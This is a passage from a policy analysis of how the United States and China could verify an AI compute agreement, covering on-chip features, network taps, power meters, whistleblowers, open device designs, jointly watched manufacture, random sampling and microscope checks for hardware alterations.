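A mandate might help if a crisis made both governments want an agreement quickly, because they would probably use whatever mechanism already existed. Aarne and Petrie expect that an international body would begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology. A mandate makes it more likely that some mechanism will exist by then, but it may be an American feature that Beijing has spent years denouncing. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one kind of flexHEG device in under two years, so a research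 programme that began soon could offer an alternative.

### Checks that need no American chip feature

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which depends on features inside the AI chip. They think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself, though they would combine several.

| Layer | How it would work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip security features | The chip keeps signed records of its work | The other side may not trust the designer or the factory |
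| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data passing between chips | Very large data flows; the strongest version needs redesigned networking hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors compare with the declared work | Imprecise, and the analysis needs computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations confidentially | Employees may be loyal or afraid |
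| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | Employees may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Each country gathers its own evidence | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

On-chip features would show most directly what a chip is doing, but Baker and colleagues consider them the hardest to secure. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Engineers often can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

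Chinese companies could also build such features. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built or announced a form of confidential computing, which lets several parties run an agreed program on private data without revealing the data to each other. A treaty could require comparable features in American and Chinese chips, but the Americans would then have to trust the features in Huawei's chips.

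Separate devices avoid part of this problem. They also solve the coverage problem, because inspectors can fit power meters to racks of Huawei Ascends as well as Nvidia chips. But a network tap on a server might have to handle 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could store only a sample of the traffic. And if power measurements were accurate to within 5%, a country with a million AI chips could hide the work of about 50,000 of them.

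The verification methods that rely on people need the least preparation. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors for GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini, and it would be hard to keep that many people quiet. A secret project could involve far fewer, especially as AI takes over more of the engineering. Baker and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face meetings between employees and inspectors, to make it harder for a government to silence whistleblowers. Even so, a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to foreign inspectors would be taking a serious risk.

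Of the eight published proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six also include short-notice inspections and five include tamper-proof cameras. For an agreement between the United States and China, inspectors using simple, separate devices look more promising than anything built into an Nvidia chip. Engineers still have to develop those devices, and a mandate that companies could satisfy with inventories or timed signals wouldn't require anyone to do so.

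### How China could check a monitoring device

Even if engineers built a small device that reliably detected forbidden training runs, Chinese officials would still want to know whether it did anything else. Tests can show that a device performs its declared function, but nobody can try every signal that might activate a hidden function. China would therefore have to examine how the device was designed and made.

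#### Open designs

The two countries could start by publishing the complete design. This would also help anyone trying to attack the device, but Aarne and Petrie point out that the main attackers would be the participating governments, which would presumably know how the system worked anyway. A simple device would be much easier to review. The Linux operating system has millions of lines of code, while some programs that keep workloads separate have only tens of thousands, according to Baker and colleagues. Reviewers could check a program that small line by line and perhaps prove mathematically that it does what its specification requires.

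The two governments would also need to control firmware updates. A chip's designer can normally approve new firmware, so a device that was clean on delivery could change later. Baker and colleagues suggest cancelling the designer's cryptographic key. The governments could then require signatures from both of them on every update.

#### Jointly watched manufacture

A published design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Besides putting staff from each side in the factory, Aarne and Petrie would have an independent organisation test every monitoring processor. If feasible, they would also lock the production machines so that switching to another design required approval from an international body. Finished devices would go to randomly chosen customers, which would prevent a saboteur from directing an altered batch to a particular data centre.

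#### Random selection

Inspectors would then take some of the finished devices apart. If someone has altered a fraction *f* of a large batch, the chance that a random sample of *n* devices includes at least one altered device is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% are altered and 300 are examined, the chance that at least one of those examined is altered is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as alterations become rarer.

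| Share of devices altered | Chance that a sample of 300 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | More than 99.9% | About 60 |
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

Both countries have to believe that the devices were chosen at random. They could each write down a secret number, exchange sealed copies, then open them and use the sum to pick serial numbers, so that neither side could steer the result alone. They would also need to repeat the selection with devices already in data centres, in case someone had swapped them after delivery.

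#### Physical examination

A good sample helps only if the examiners can recognise an altered device. Suppose every altered device has the same alteration, and there is a 50% chance that the examiners' methods can reveal it at all. The chance of discovering it with a sample of 300 then falls from 95% to about 48%, and examining 3,000 devices would raise it only to 50%.

Researchers have tested this kind of examination on real chips. IACR (2022), an association of cryptology researchers, published a summary of an experiment in which one team created small differences between four chips and their digital designs, and another looked for them by comparing the designs with microscope images. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. The results were encouraging, but the examiners missed some changes on the smallest chips, according to Ruhr University Bochum's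 *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later found that some circuit elements with different functions look alike in such images, and they recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid them.

The most advanced AI chips are made with much newer processes than 28 nanometres, which strengthens the case for a separate device made with older technology.

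#### Limits on communication

China could also try to make any hidden function useless. Baker and colleagues suggest that the country under inspection physically limit how much and what kind of information the monitoring equipment can send out. In a jointly secured facility, American inspectors could control the computers that analysed Chinese data, while Chinese guards controlled the building and every connection out of it. The inspectors might leave with only a yes-or-no answer. China would then rely less on its experts finding every flaw in the device.

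### Which of Beijing's objections would remain

These steps would do the most to address the complaint that nobody outside Nvidia can confirm what its chips do. Chinese engineers could inspect a small, open, jointly built device in a way they cannot inspect an H20. The Nvidia chip beside it would stay as secret as it is now, but the agreement would not depend on trusting that chip.

A device that only took measurements could also settle the fear of remote shutdown. For example, a sensor clamped around a power cable cannot cut the current, and Chinese engineers could confirm this by looking at it. But the same fear would apply if the agreement used compliance-locked chips to deal with hidden data centres.

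The data security problem would be only partly solved. One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but 20 can distinguish among about a million possibilities, so China would want to limit the number and subject of the questions. It might accept such questions about commercial data centres and still refuse them about military ones.

Open designs and careful sampling would do almost nothing to keep the locations of data centres secret. A list of China's largest data centres would be useful to American military planners even if China got the equivalent American list in return.

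Examining hardware also cannot answer the charge that Washington wants to hold China back. Negotiators could address part of this charge by barring both governments from using treaty inspections to enforce export controls. If Beijing accepted inspections without such a rule, it would be giving BIS a list of smuggled chips.
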